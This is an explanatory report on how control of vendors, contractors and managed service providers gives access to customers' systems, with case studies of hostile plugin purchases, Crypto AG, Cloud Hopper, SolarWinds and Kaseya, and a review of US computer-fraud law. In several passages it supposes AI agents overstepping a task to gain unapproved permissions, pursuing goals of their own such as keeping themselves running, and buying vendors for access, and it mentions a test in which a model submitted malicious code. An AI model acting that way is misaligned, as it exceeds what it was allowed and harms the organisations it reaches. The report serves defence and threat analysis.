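# Corporate acquisitions and contracts as a route for autonomous AI agents to gain system access

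## What does it mean to gain access through a company or a contract?

Most organisations give vendors, the outside companies or people that supply their software or services, access to their computer systems. A law practice pays a firm to keep its email running, a hospital lets the maker of its scanners connect remotely to service them, and nearly everyone runs software that its publisher can later change. Someone who takes over a vendor, gets hired as one or pretends to be one can reach the customer's systems without breaking in. People have done all three. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as email, payments and code, might do the same.

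No one has documented an AI agent acquiring a company to get into a computer system. The evidence is indirect. It comes from people who used the same means and from agents that have so far done things resembling parts of the process.

### What a vendor can already reach

The deepest access usually belongs to a managed service provider, a vendor that runs other organisations' computer systems for them. *Protecting against cyber threats to managed service providers and their customers* (2022), an advisory by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and British, Canadian and American agencies, explains that these providers usually need both a trusted network connection and privileged access, meaning rights to change a system, read its protected data or install software on it. In day-to-day remote administration, a technician at the provider opens a session on the customer's server and works as if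 sitting in front of it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1199 Trusted Relationship* describes a similar arrangement built into Microsoft's office software, where a customer can grant a Microsoft partner or reseller "delegated administrator" permissions.

A software publisher can reach a customer's machines through its update channel, which delivers new versions of its software, often automatically, without the publisher ever logging in. A customer who checked a program carefully two years ago will still run whatever the publisher sends today. This is what made it worthwhile for a hostile buyer to purchase WordPress plugins (add-ons for website software) in 2025–26.

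Other vendors' software connects directly to the client's software. These connections use service accounts, which belong to software rather than a person, and access tokens, which are strings of characters that a program presents in place of a password. A payroll company might hold a token that lets its software read staff records every night without a person involved at either company.

Contractors who maintain a building can also have access to its computer systems. *Trusted Relationship*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists heating, elevator and physical-security contractors alongside IT firms. The customer may intend a heating contractor's access to cover only the heating controls, but those controls may be on the same network as the customer's other systems.

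Finally, many vendors keep copies of customer data on their own machines, so whoever controls such a vendor has the data without touching the customer's systems. The customer can quickly disable the vendor's accounts, but that doesn't recover the copies. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners point out that customers can also overlook disabling a provider's accounts when a contract ends. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, warned in 2024 guidance that organisations which fail to monitor those accounts may not notice when they are abused.

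A large share of security breaches already involve vendors. Verizon's announcement of its yearly data breach study, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), reports that third parties were involved in 48% of breaches, up 60% from the previous edition, and that software flaws were the way in for 31%. The incidents date from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The two shares can overlap, since an intruder may use a software flaw to get into a vendor, and the 48% does not separate vendors that were hacked from those that were bought or impersonated. The 48% is therefore good evidence that vendor access is worth having, but very little evidence of how often anyone gets it by purchase or contract.

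### Three routes into one office

An accounting practice with thirty staff and no IT department might pay a local firm of six technicians to look after its computers. The technicians can then log in to every machine, hold the administrator password for the email system, and keep the nightly backups, which contain the tax returns of the practice's clients.

An ordinary hacker might notice that the practice has not installed a patch for a flaw in its remote-login software. The hacker sends the software input that its designers did not foresee, and the software lets the hacker in, which nobody meant it to do. Installing the patch fixes the flaw.

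Suppose the founder of the IT firm retires and sells the business. This is a change of control, a transfer of the power to direct a company or a software project. The buyer now directs the technicians and owns the accounts and the backups. The practice has no flaw to patch, and logins still come from the usual firm, at the usual hours, with the right passwords. The practice could have objected at the time of the sale if it had heard about it. Control can also pass without a sale of the whole company, such as through the appointment of a new director or, in a volunteer software project, the handover of the maintainer's account.

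Contracting works differently because the customer makes a new choice. Someone might underbid the IT firm and win the practice's business, or join the firm as a remote technician. The newcomer starts with no history. A vendor must pass vendor vetting, the checks a customer makes before and after giving it access, and a technician must pass the firm's hiring checks. How much access the newcomer gets depends on how generous the customer is. A customer that follows the rule of least privilege gives each user, vendor or program only the access its task needs.

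Social engineering means gaining access by deceiving people, and it requires no contract. For example, an impostor might call an office, say that its IT firm needs a login code, and get the receptionist to read it out. The real IT firm knows nothing about the call, so the office can expose the impostor by calling the firm on the number it already has. This check fails if an attacker has bought the firm, because the firm will truthfully confirm that the caller works there.

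The last two routes, contracting and impersonation, are hard to tell apart when a contractor applies under a false name. The case counts as contracting if the customer agreed to a new relationship, however badly misled it was, and as impersonation if the applicant exploits a relationship the customer has with somebody else.

Breaking into the IT firm to reach the practice is indirect hacking, not any of these. It is a common form of supply-chain compromise, which means reaching a target through a product or service it already trusts. Much security advice is written with this case in mind and treats the vendor as a fellow victim. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners address many of their recommendations to providers. If the provider's owner is the adversary, those recommendations no longer protect the customer, who can rely only on the measures customers can take themselves,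 such as confining the provider's accounts to the systems it manages, logging what they do, and auditing them. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code on a phone, stops a thief who has stolen a technician's password, but it doesn't stop an owner whose staff hold the phones.

### Who or what directs the agent

An agent on any of these routes might just be a tool of a criminal group or an intelligence service, which picks the target and provides the money while the agent writes the bids, answers the emails and keeps the false paperwork consistent. The agent may make this work cheaper, but the motive predates AI. The relevant evidence is then mostly about people, and comes from court cases and from investigations of hostile purchases and fake contractors.

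An agent might also overstep while doing a legitimate task. For example, a user might ask it to connect two companies' systems, and the agent might get a permission it lacks in a way that nobody approved. The evidence for this comes from tests and incident reports, including the UK AI Security Institute's account of a July 2026 test in which a model submitted malicious code to a real software project.

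The agent might instead pursue a goal that no person gave it, such as keeping itself running, and use a company to achieve it. Nobody has recorded such an agent buying a vendor. The concern is based on experiments and on arguments about what such an agent would have reason to do.

The accounting practice cannot see the motives of whoever controls the IT firm, but it mostly doesn't need to, because narrower permissions for the firm limit the damage either way. Defences against criminals and against agents with their own goals therefore overlap a good deal. Evidence about one threat is less useful for assessing the other. A run of criminal purchases doesn't show whether agents form goals of their own, and an experiment in which a model deceives its users doesn't show that it could complete a company purchase involving lawyers and a bank. Deterrence also differs, because the threat of prison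 only works on people.

### Permission and its misuse in US law

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, depends on whether a person had permission. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a person commits an offence by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", or by exceeding authorised access, and thereby obtaining information from it. "Without authorization" applies to outsiders, and *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* gives a thief with a stolen password as the standard case. People exceed authorised access when they may use the computer but obtain or alter information there that they are "not entitled so to obtain or alter". For two decades, courts disagreed about whether a bad purpose was enough to mean that someone had exceeded authorised access, or even acted "without authorization".

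The broadest answer came in *Shurgard Storage Centers v. Safeguard Self Storage*, a civil case from 2000. An employee had emailed trade secrets to a competitor before leaving to join it. The court applied a rule from the law of agency, under which people who act on another's behalf lose their authority if they secretly acquire adverse interests. It concluded that the employee had therefore also lost permission to use the computers. By that reasoning, a vendor secretly working for a hostile buyer could lose its authorisation on the day of the sale. The law professor Orin Kerr objected in *Cybercrime's Scope* (2003) that the rule makes criminal liability depend on motive, and in effect outlaws using an office computer for anything but work. Kerr contrasted it with a Maryland case about a system administrator who locked his employer's files behind passwords and then claimed to have forgotten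 them. The Maryland court threw out the conviction for unauthorised access because the administrator had permission to use the system.

In June 2021 the Supreme Court adopted the narrow reading of the Act. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had searched a law-enforcement database for licence-plate information for personal profit. His login was valid, but department policy forbade the search. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains the 6–3 ruling with an example from the case. A user with permission to open Folder Y does not break the Act by opening it for a forbidden reason, but may well break it by getting into Folder X, which is off limits. Justice Thomas, dissenting, compared this to land, where someone with permission to enter for one purpose trespasses by using the entry for another.

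In the accounting practice example, if the IT firm's technicians are allowed to open the tax returns as part of their job, and one of them copies the returns for the firm's new owner, that looks like Folder Y. The Congressional Research Service gives a close parallel, in which an employee with access to business records for billing sells them to a competitor or a foreign government, and concludes that the Act does not cover it. If the practice had limited the firm's accounts to the mail server, and the technician had worked around that limit, that would be Folder X. Least privilege therefore has a legal effect as well as a technical one, because the limits it sets determine when misuse becomes unauthorised access.

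The Court left open, in a footnote, whether written limits such as a contract clause can count without a technical barrier. Under *9-48.000*, the Department of Justice charging policy updated in May 2022, federal prosecutors bring cases of exceeding authorised access only where code or configuration divides the computer into areas, with a narrow exception for agreements that forbid access to particular files in all circumstances. They also won't argue that permission ended automatically because a condition in a contract was met. So if a clause cancelled the IT firm's access on any change of ownership, the Department would probably not treat the next login as a crime on that basis alone. It would treat logins as criminal once the firm had received and understood an unambiguous written revocation. The policy does not bind courts, and victims can bring civil suits.

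One part of the Act applies regardless of how someone gained access. It punishes a person who knowingly sends a program, code or command and so intentionally causes damage without authorisation. Damage means impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. A vendor that pushes a destructive update can fall under this provision even if it had every right to push updates. Secretly copying data fits much less easily, because the original data stays in place.

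In criminal law, whether a lie voids consent often depends on what the lie is about. A lie about what the victim is agreeing to voids consent, but a lie about a side matter usually doesn't. A man who borrows a car for a few minutes and keeps it for hours has broken a promise, but he had consent to drive. Kerr proposes the same line for computers. Logging in with another person's password is access without authorisation, but breaking a promise about how you will use your own account is not. By that reading, an impostor who phones for a login code is an intruder, while a contractor who wins a real account by lying about their intentions is not. This proposal isn't settled law. Kerr concedes that courts choose where the line falls, and they tend to treat most trickery used to get into a private home as voiding consent. A purchase fits neither category well, because the practice gave its permission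 to the IT firm, which is still the same company after the sale, and perhaps nobody has lied about anything.

Lying to win a contract can still be a crime in itself. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a painting company had won public contracts in Philadelphia by falsely stating that it would buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. The painting was satisfactory and the state lost no money, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the convictions (Congressional Research Service, *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes*, 2025). It held that wire fraud, which is fraud by electronic communication and carries a maximum of twenty years in prison or more, requires no economic loss. The lie used to obtain money or property only has to be material, which roughly means that it matters to the victim's decision. A bidder who lies to the accounting practice about who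 controls the bidder's business could therefore commit wire fraud by collecting fees, even if the service is good. Silence is harder to prosecute. The Congressional Research Service discusses an executive who hid kickbacks from an employer, and says it remains to be seen whether courts would uphold a charge based on that kind of concealment. The same uncertainty seems to apply to a new owner who doesn't mention the sale.

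These offences also need an offender, and with an AI agent it may be unclear who that is. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a case about a browser assistant that shops on Amazon for its users. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls it the first federal appeals ruling on how the Act applies to AI agents. The court reasoned that when a user gives the assistant a task, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", not the company that made the assistant (quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the holding is tied to the facts presented. The court's reasoning works when a criminal directs the agent, because the criminal is the user. It is less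 useful when an agent exceeds its instructions, because the user never asked for the access, and an agent with a goal of its own has no user in this sense. The Act defines a "person" as an individual, a firm, a corporation or some "legal or other entity", and does not mention software acting alone.

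## What happens when a trusted vendor is bought by someone hostile?

Hostile purchases are easiest to study in website software, because the code is public and investigators can compare each release with the previous one. They have reconstructed two purchases almost day by day and have the payment record for one.

### Essential Plugin

WordPress plugins come from a directory at WordPress.org, which also delivers their updates. A plugin runs on the website's server and can usually read or change anything on the site.

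Essential Plugin was a small Indian business that offered more than 30 free plugins, such as countdown timers, logo sliders and FAQ pages, and sold paid versions. It took in $91,667 in 2024 with a profit margin of 76%, according to *From Plugin to Payday*, a promotional case study by Flippa, the online marketplace that handled the sale. Sales had surged during the pandemic but had dropped by 35–45% by late 2024. Minesh Shah, one of the founders, didn't want to keep putting money in, so he put the business up for sale. He was ready to accept an offer when Flippa's matching software found another buyer, known only as "Kris", who bid 30% more. Shah recalled Kris saying, "We want the assets, the traffic, the reputation." A broker reviewed the documents and guided the transfer, and the deal closed in early 2025, six weeks after Kris's first message. Flippa gives the price only as "6-figures".

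In Anchor Hosting's *Someone Bought 30 WordPress Plugins and Planted a Backdoor* (2026), Austin Ginder, who runs a web-hosting company, traces what happened next. The new owner's WordPress.org account dates from 12 May 2025, and the old account made its last changes that week. On 8 August the new account released its first update. The update notes mentioned only a compatibility check, but the update also added 191 lines of code containing a backdoor, a hidden way into a system. It let whoever ran Essential Plugin's server run commands on any site with the plugin. Patchstack (2026), a security company, dates the change to September, perhaps because the buyer did not update every plugin at once.

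The buyer then left the backdoor alone for about eight months. On 5 and 6 April 2026 the server started sending instructions, and sites running the plugins began serving spam links and fake pages. Only Google's crawler, the program that reads web pages for the search engine, could see the spam, so the sites looked normal to their owners. On 7 April WordPress.org permanently closed all 31 of the company's plugins. The next day it forced an update onto the affected sites to disable the backdoor.

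Ginder began investigating after a client forwarded a warning from the WordPress.org team that had appeared on a site's dashboard. He compared daily backups of the site and found that one configuration file had almost tripled, from 3,345 to 9,540 bytes, within a window of less than seven hours on 6 April. He then worked back through 939 saved snapshots to the August update, and from there to the sale. Flippa had publicly described the sale in a case study in July 2025, the month before the backdoor went in, including the buyer's background in search-engine marketing, cryptocurrency and online gambling.

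The forced update did not repair the altered configuration files, so sites already compromised kept serving spam until someone fixed them by hand. Ginder found 12 of the company's plugins across 22 customers' sites.

Wordfence (2026), which makes security software for WordPress, published a vulnerability record for the case on 9 April, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. It attributed the vulnerability to the sale of the plugins to a malicious buyer. Administrators mostly use such records to decide which updates to install quickly. Here the update itself installed the backdoor, so administrators who updated promptly got it sooner than those who didn't.

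### Display Widgets

A week before writing about Essential Plugin, Ginder had written about Widget Logic, another WordPress plugin that turned malicious after a new owner bought it. The method dates back to at least 2017, when a buyer did the same with Display Widgets, a plugin that about 200,000 websites used.

Stephanie Wells, the plugin's original author, shared the records of that sale with Wordfence, which published them in *The Man Behind Plugin Spam*. The buyer had written to Wells through her website's contact form, offering to "take away the stress" of looking after the plugin. It was no longer a core part of her business, and she agreed. The buyer signed a contract in the name of a British company and paid $15,000 through PayPal on 19 May 2017. In one email he admitted to hiding his purchases from WordPress.org, which he said did not like people trading plugins, but only Wells saw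 this warning sign at the time.

The buyer's first release came out on 21 June. The next day David Law, a search-engine consultant, told WordPress.org that the plugin was downloading a large file from an outside server, which the directory's rules forbid. WordPress.org removed it, and a week later the buyer released a new version that let him publish pages on any site running the plugin. In July a user reported spam on his own site. WordPress.org removed the plugin four times between June and September, according to Wordfence's *Display Widgets Plugin Includes Malicious Code to Publish Spam on WP Sites*. The spam advertised payday loans, a business the buyer was in. Wordfence's *9 WordPress Plugins Targeted in Coordinated 4.5-Year Spam Campaign* ties the same person to nine plugins in all.

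WordPress.org had removed the plugin twice, for other reasons, before anyone recognised the malicious code. Law had complained about the outside download and the plugin's logging of visitors. The directory's staff treated these as rule violations that a legitimate publisher could fix, so they kept letting him back in.

### What an installation costs

These sales give a rough price for access. InfoQ's *Attacker Bought 30 WordPress Plugins on Flippa and Backdoored All of Them* (2026) reports that Essential Plugin's plugins had 400,000 installations. The buyer paid a six-figure price, between $100,000 and $999,999, which works out to roughly $0.25 to $2.50 per installation.

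The figure of 400,000 installations may be too high. Patchstack lists 22 of the plugins, with about 180,000 active installations in total. The true total is larger, because the directory rounds its figures down and nine plugins are missing from the list. But even with generous rounding, the missing plugins would need more installations on average than the listed ones to bring the total to 400,000. With 180,000 installations, the range becomes $0.56 to $5.56 per installation.

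A sold Flippa listing, *Another Wordpress Plugin Business*, gives a rough estimate of the price. It doesn't name Essential Plugin, but it has the same founding year, profit margin, daily downloads, seller's country and broker. Flippa valued that business at 3.2 times its yearly profit, or 2.5 times its revenue. A monthly profit of $5,806 is about $70,000 a year, and either multiple then gives a price of roughly $225,000. The multiples may reflect the asking price rather than the final one.

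| Purchase | Price | Installations | Price per installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential Plugin, InfoQ's count | $100,000–$999,999 | 400,000 | $0.25–$2.50 |
| Essential Plugin, Patchstack's partial count | $100,000–$999,999 | 180,000 | $0.56–$5.56 |
| Essential Plugin, estimated price | about $225,000 | 180,000–400,000 | $0.56–$1.25 |
| Display Widgets | $15,000 | 200,000 | $0.075 |

The Display Widgets figure is the most reliable because it comes from a payment record and a single published count. The gap between the two cases is partly due to Essential Plugin having paying customers and a profit, while Display Widgets had become a sideline for its owner.

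That profit also means the table overstates what the access cost Essential Plugin's buyer. The price was 3.2 times yearly profit, so if sales had held up, a patient buyer could have kept the business running, earned the price back in a little over three years, and had the access almost for free. The actual buyer used it for spam and lost everything within three days, because WordPress.org permanently closed the plugins.

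On the other hand, most of these installations are worth little to an intruder. Control of a testimonial slider gives control of the website it runs on, which for a small business may hold only a few pages of text and a contact form. It doesn't normally give access to the firm's payroll or office network. One site can also run several of the plugins, so 400,000 installations means fewer than 400,000 sites. Both buyers used the plugins for bulk advertising, which depends more on the number of sites than on who owns them.

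The average price of 50 cents per installation is also misleading if the buyer is after one particular customer, because the buyer still has to buy the whole vendor. That would have cost perhaps $225,000 for Essential Plugin. The accounting practice's IT firm might cost a similar sum and give much deeper access. Sellers price small businesses by their profits, as Flippa's multiples show, not by how sensitive their customers' data is. A struggling vendor with important customers can therefore be cheap compared with the access it holds.

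### Polyfill.io

Free components also end up on the websites of large organisations. Polyfill.io supplied a script that helped older browsers support newer web features. Site owners linked to the script in their pages instead of installing a copy, so each visitor's browser fetched it directly from the polyfill.io domain. Whoever controlled the domain could change the script for every site at once, without anyone having to accept an update.

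In February 2024 the Chinese company Funnull, which runs a network for delivering web content, took over the domain and the project's GitHub account (SecurityWeek, 2024). By June the script was redirecting some visitors on phones to other sites, including a sports-betting site. After website owners complained about the odd behaviour, researchers at the security companies Sansec and cside confirmed that the domain was injecting malicious code. The script's users included the software company Intuit and the World Economic Forum, according to TechTarget.

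Sansec put the number of affected sites at more than 100,000, and most news reports repeated it. cside argues in *The Polyfill.io web supply chain attack* that the real number was over 490,000, and that 100,000 was just the default limit on results from the search tool PublicWWW. cside sells protection against this kind of attack, so it has a reason to prefer the larger number, but its explanation for the suspiciously round one is plausible. Both figures count sites that loaded the script, and nobody seems to have published a reliable count of the visitors it redirected. The sale price isn't public either, so the cost per site is unknown.

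### Crypto AG

The longest-running case involved Crypto AG, a Swiss company that was one of the leading makers of cipher machines, which scramble messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence agency, secretly bought the company in June 1970, according to the University of Warwick's *Operation Rubicon*. The German broadcaster DW reports that from 1970 the two agencies rigged the machines to read customers' messages, and that more than 120 countries bought the company's equipment. The customers included governments and their militaries.

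The United States had influence over the company before the purchase. According to the National Security Archive (2020), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, Hagelin met the American codebreaker William Friedman in Washington in 1951. The meeting reportedly laid the basis for a "gentlemen's understanding" that gave the United States control over the company's devices. Such an arrangement depends on the person who made it, and the agencies bought the company when Hagelin retired. Firms often change hands when a founder retires, so a customer would find nothing strange in the sale.

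Keeping Crypto AG's ownership secret required help. Crypto Museum, whose researchers Paul Reuvers and Marc Simons advised the journalists who investigated the case, reports that a Liechtenstein law firm, an accounting firm and the electronics companies Siemens and Motorola, among others, played roles. Few private buyers could arrange that much help. So although the case is good evidence of what owning a vendor can yield, it is weak evidence that an ordinary criminal, or an AI agent with some money, could do the same.

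The *Washington Post*, the German broadcaster ZDF and Swiss television reported the full story in February 2020, half a century after the purchase. The customers had bought the machines to keep foreign intelligence services from reading their messages.

### What the customers knew

The buyers inherited the trust that customers had placed in the sellers. Neither a second login code nor cryptographic proof of where a release came from protects against a hostile owner, because the release does come from the publisher.

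Customers heard about the sales late, from someone other than the buyer, or not at all. Ginder points out that WordPress.org had no system for reviewing transfers or telling users about them. Display Widgets' former owners announced the sale on their own website. But when users raised it on the WordPress.org forum, someone posting from the new owner's account denied it and complained about "fake information".

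Polyfill.io's users got the clearest warning. When Funnull bought the service, the original developers urged everyone to stop using it immediately, according to TechRadar's *Polyfill attack redirected victims to gambling sites*. The web-infrastructure companies Cloudflare and Fastly set up safe copies of the script that site owners could switch to. Four months later, more than 100,000 sites were still loading the script from Funnull. Many owners had probably never seen the warning, and some may not have known that their pages used the script, since a web designer could have added it years before. A public announcement therefore isn't enough unless it reaches someone who knows the software is there and can remove it.

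### How the buyers were found out

In the web cases, people noticed the software misbehaving and only then looked at who owned it. Law saw an unexpected download, and Polyfill.io users saw their visitors redirected to other sites. WordPress.org acted on Essential Plugin a day or two after the backdoor became active, having missed it for the eight months it was dormant. Crypto AG, by contrast, was exposed by journalists long after the fact.

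This way of catching hostile owners works best when they do something visible. Spam and redirects only make money if search engines or visitors see them, so other people eventually notice them too. A buyer who quietly copied data, or simply waited, would be much harder to notice. Using another name, the person who bought Display Widgets had also bought a plugin called Finance Calculator for $600, but never changed its code. The buyer had owned it for months when its author, Ciprian Popescu, learned what had happened to Display Widgets and removed the buyer's access. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent owners who acted visibly, and nobody knows how many vendors have hostile owners who haven't yet done anything.

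Any check on the buyers would have fallen to the seller, the marketplace or the directory, because the known sums were far too small for merger review. For Display Widgets, a simple identity check would have found nothing wrong. Wordfence found the company named on the contract in the British company register, at the same address and with a real director. A more thorough search might have raised suspicion, because spam from another plugin the year before had advertised a website registered in the buyer's name. Kris's background in gambling marketing was also public, but many honest buyers of web businesses have a similar background.

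Funnull looked worse. TechRadar describes it as little known and most likely fake. The security company Silent Push later reported in *Unveiling Triad Nexus* that it had been tracking Funnull for over two years as a host for investment scams and fake trading apps. Someone with access to that research could have objected to the sale, but nobody was responsible for asking about Funnull.

Even a good check on buyers would produce many false alarms. Mark Maunder, Wordfence's founder, wrote in 2017 that plugins occasionally change owners and that this "very rarely" goes badly. If he is right, a warning about a new owner is weak evidence by itself that the next release is unsafe, and is more useful as a reason to read that release carefully. In the case of Essential Plugin, a reviewer would then have read the update that contained the backdoor.

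The known buyers were people, or agencies run by people. Kris's identity is still unclear. The registration for Essential Plugin's website later gave a name in Zurich, while the matching Flippa listing places the buyer in Malta. But Shah and the broker both dealt with Kris during the negotiations, and nothing suggests that an AI agent was involved. The smaller purchases show how little a seller may learn about a buyer. Wells received emails, a signed contract and a payment, and Popescu sold to someone using an alias, who revealed his identity by signing one message with his real first name. An AI agent could write emails like these, but it would still need a payment account and, for a sale like Wells's, a company and a signature.

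Since 5 June 2026, WordPress.org has held every plugin release, currently for six hours, before sending it to websites through the update channel, according to David Perez's *Automated security review for plugin releases* (2026), a post on the directory team's blog. During the wait, several AI models and a malware scanner examine what has changed. On 28 July someone added a backdoor to a plugin with around 20,000 installations. The automated review gave the release a high risk score, and the waiting period kept it from going out as an update, but the plugin could still be downloaded until the team closed it, 26 minutes after Wordfence alerted them. Since then, a high score has blocked a release automatically.

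A review like this checks the code regardless of who owns the plugin, so it would apply equally to a thief, a hostile buyer and an honest developer who makes a mistake. It might well have caught the Essential Plugin update, which added its backdoor in a single release that anyone could read. Perez acknowledges that it will sometimes block harmless releases, and one success is too little to show how often it will miss harmful ones. It also needs someone between the vendor and the customer who can hold a release back, as WordPress.org can for the plugins in its directory. There was no one in that position for Polyfill.io, whose script went straight from the owner's domain to visitors' browsers, or for Crypto AG, whose customers bought their machines from the company that had rigged them.

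## How much can be reached through a contractor or managed service provider?

The people who bought plugins mostly got control of small websites with little on them. A managed service provider can reach its customers' office computers, email and backups, so a hostile owner could do far more damage to each customer. Investigators have documented several break-ins at vendors in detail, and these are the best evidence of how far that access extends.

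### Why one login opens many customers

A provider makes money by having a few technicians look after many customers. The accounting practice's IT firm, for instance, might have six technicians and forty customers with thirty computers each. That is 1,200 computers, too many to visit whenever a patch comes out, so the firm installs a small management program on each one. The program runs commands sent from a central server at the firm, and it has administrator rights because it needs them to install software. A technician can log in to the server once and send a patch to all 1,200 computers.

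An intruder who logs in as a managed service provider's technician can do whatever that technician can, without finding a flaw in any customer's systems or guessing any customer's password. Customers' computers will run what the provider's server sends, however good the customers' own security is.

Suppose an office that runs its own computers has a 2% chance of a serious break-in each year. Forty such offices can expect a total of 0.8 break-ins a year, and they will almost never all have one in the same year. If all forty hire one provider, which has the same 2% chance of a break-in that spreads to every customer, the expected number is still 0.8 a year, but all forty offices are broken into at once, about once every fifty years on average. Hiring the provider may still be sensible for each office, since a professional firm probably installs patches faster than an office with no IT staff.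 However, serving all forty offices makes the provider a much better target than any one of them.

If the IT firm costs $225,000, roughly the estimated price of Essential Plugin, its buyer pays about $5,600 per office, or a little under $190 per computer. The price per office is around ten thousand times the roughly 50 cents that a plugin installation cost, but the buyer gets administrator rights over the whole office and a copy of its backups.

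### Cloud Hopper

The hacking group APT10 first attacked companies directly and later went through their providers. From about 2006, its members emailed employees attachments that installed malicious software when opened, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* (2018). One email to a helicopter manufacturer had the subject line "C17 Antenna problems" and seemed to come from a communications company. The group used such emails to get into at least about 90 computers at more than 45 technology companies and US government agencies.

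By 2014 the group had also started attacking managed service providers. It installed malware on a provider's computers, stole administrators' passwords, and used them to log in to the computers of the provider's clients. The attackers connected by remote desktop, much as a technician would, and got into client computers that had no malware on them, so a malware scan would not have warned the client beforehand.

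The group reached clients in at least 12 countries, including Brazil and Japan, through one provider with offices in New York. The indictment lists 14 victim companies in the campaign against providers, among them a global financial institution, a healthcare company and a mining company. Prosecutors present the list as a minimum and don't say how many clients each provider had, so the ratio of clients to providers can't be calculated from it.

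The group kept operating after it was exposed. In April 2017 the accounting firm PwC UK and the defence company BAE Systems uncovered the campaign, known as Operation Cloud Hopper, according to Security Affairs. Soon after a public report listed its internet domains that month, the group switched to new domains and new versions of its software. In December 2018 the United States charged two alleged members, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, both living in China. The U.S. Department of Justice emphasises in its press release, *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*, that these are accusations and that the law presumes both men innocent.

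Prosecutors say that Zhu and Zhang worked for a company in Tianjin and acted in association with China's Ministry of State Security. If so, the group had a company, ties to a state and several years to target providers, and it could probably have founded or bought a small one. Nothing in the indictment suggests that anyone tried, perhaps because stealing passwords worked well enough.

### SolarWinds

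Counts of affected customers can be very misleading. The best-known example is the attack on SolarWinds, a Texas software company. Its Orion software monitors an organisation's network, and to do that it often holds passwords for the devices it monitors. Intruders got into the system SolarWinds used to build Orion and added a backdoor to updates released between March and June 2020. SolarWinds signed the updates without knowing about the backdoor, so they carried its genuine digital signature.

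In December 2020 SolarWinds told the US securities regulator that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version. The backdoor sent the intruders basic information about each network, and they chose to enter only a small share of them. In February 2021 Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser at the White House, said the victims were nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, or about 0.6% of 18,000. SolarWinds later estimated that the intruders had used the backdoor to enter the networks of fewer than 100 customers.

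Neuberger's count may also include organisations that the intruders entered some other way. Brandon Wales, then acting head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, told the *Wall Street Journal* in January 2021 that about 30% of the campaign's victims had no direct connection to SolarWinds.

The figure of 18,000 still measures how many networks the intruders could have tried to enter, and all of those customers had to check their systems. The intruders had reasons to enter only some of them. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, which presumably cared about some networks much more than others and wanted to stay unnoticed. But entering and searching a network also takes skilled work, and AI agents could reduce the effort required. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, mentions a hacker who reportedly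 used AI agents to break into more than 100 business websites over several weeks, out of more than 1,200 targets. Someone with such help might enter far more than 0.6% of the networks open to them.

The security company FireEye, an Orion customer, ended the operation. It noticed that someone had registered a second phone for login codes on an employee's account and traced the intrusion to Orion. FireEye published its findings on 13 December 2020, almost nine months after the first affected update.

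### Kaseya

Kaseya makes server software that IT firms use to manage their customers' computers. On 2 July 2021, the criminal group REvil used flaws in that software to take control of servers belonging to Kaseya's customers, many of them managed service providers. It then used the servers to send ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Every computer that one of these servers managed was a possible target.

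Kaseya announced a few days later that the attackers had compromised fewer than 60 of its customers directly, and fewer than 1,500 businesses further down the chain. These figures give a ratio of 25 businesses per customer, but the true ratio could be higher or lower because both are upper limits. A second statement from Kaseya and a count by Huntress, a security company that works with managed service providers, provide a rough check.

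| Source of the figures | Kaseya customers hit | Businesses further down | Businesses per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaseya, upper limits | under 60 | under 1,500 | about 25 |
| Kaseya, second statement | about 50 | 800–1,500 | 16–30 |
| Huntress | about 30 | over 1,000 | over 33 |

Some of the customers in Kaseya's figures were not providers and had no clients, so the number of businesses per provider was probably somewhat higher than the overall ratio. A few dozen seems about right.

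Kaseya also said it had more than 35,000 customers, who together looked after 800,000 to 1,000,000 small businesses. That comes to between 23 and 29 businesses per customer, very close to the ratio among those REvil hit, so REvil seems to have reached most of the clients of a provider whose server it controlled. But this compares only averages, and providers vary a lot in size.

The attack harmed no more than 0.2% of the businesses that Kaseya's customers looked after. The flaws affected only customers who ran the server on their own premises, and Kaseya told them within hours to switch their servers off. A Dutch volunteer group had reported flaws in the software to Kaseya that April, and Kaseya was still working on the fixes when REvil attacked. Kaseya released the patch on 11 July and later that month obtained a key that unlocked the victims' files.

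The Swedish supermarket chain Coop, one of the best-known victims, was not a Kaseya customer. One of its suppliers used Kaseya's software to manage Coop's checkouts, and when the checkouts stopped working, Coop closed most of its roughly 800 shops. Coop could have thoroughly checked that supplier's ownership and finances without learning about a flaw in software the supplier had bought from another company.

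### Marks and Spencer

In April 2025 intruders got into the computer systems of the British retailer Marks and Spencer. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that July that the intruders had used "sophisticated impersonation" and that a third party was involved. Press reports focused on the IT help desk, which the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services ran for the retailer. Help desks reset forgotten passwords, so an impostor who deceives the help desk staff can gain an employee's access. Tata Consultancy Services denied that anyone had compromised its systems or users.

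Marks and Spencer took systems offline to contain the attack. It took no online orders for 46 days, from 25 April until 10 June. It expected the attack to reduce its operating profit by around £300 million before insurance payments and other savings. The intruders also took customers' personal data, including contact details and order histories.

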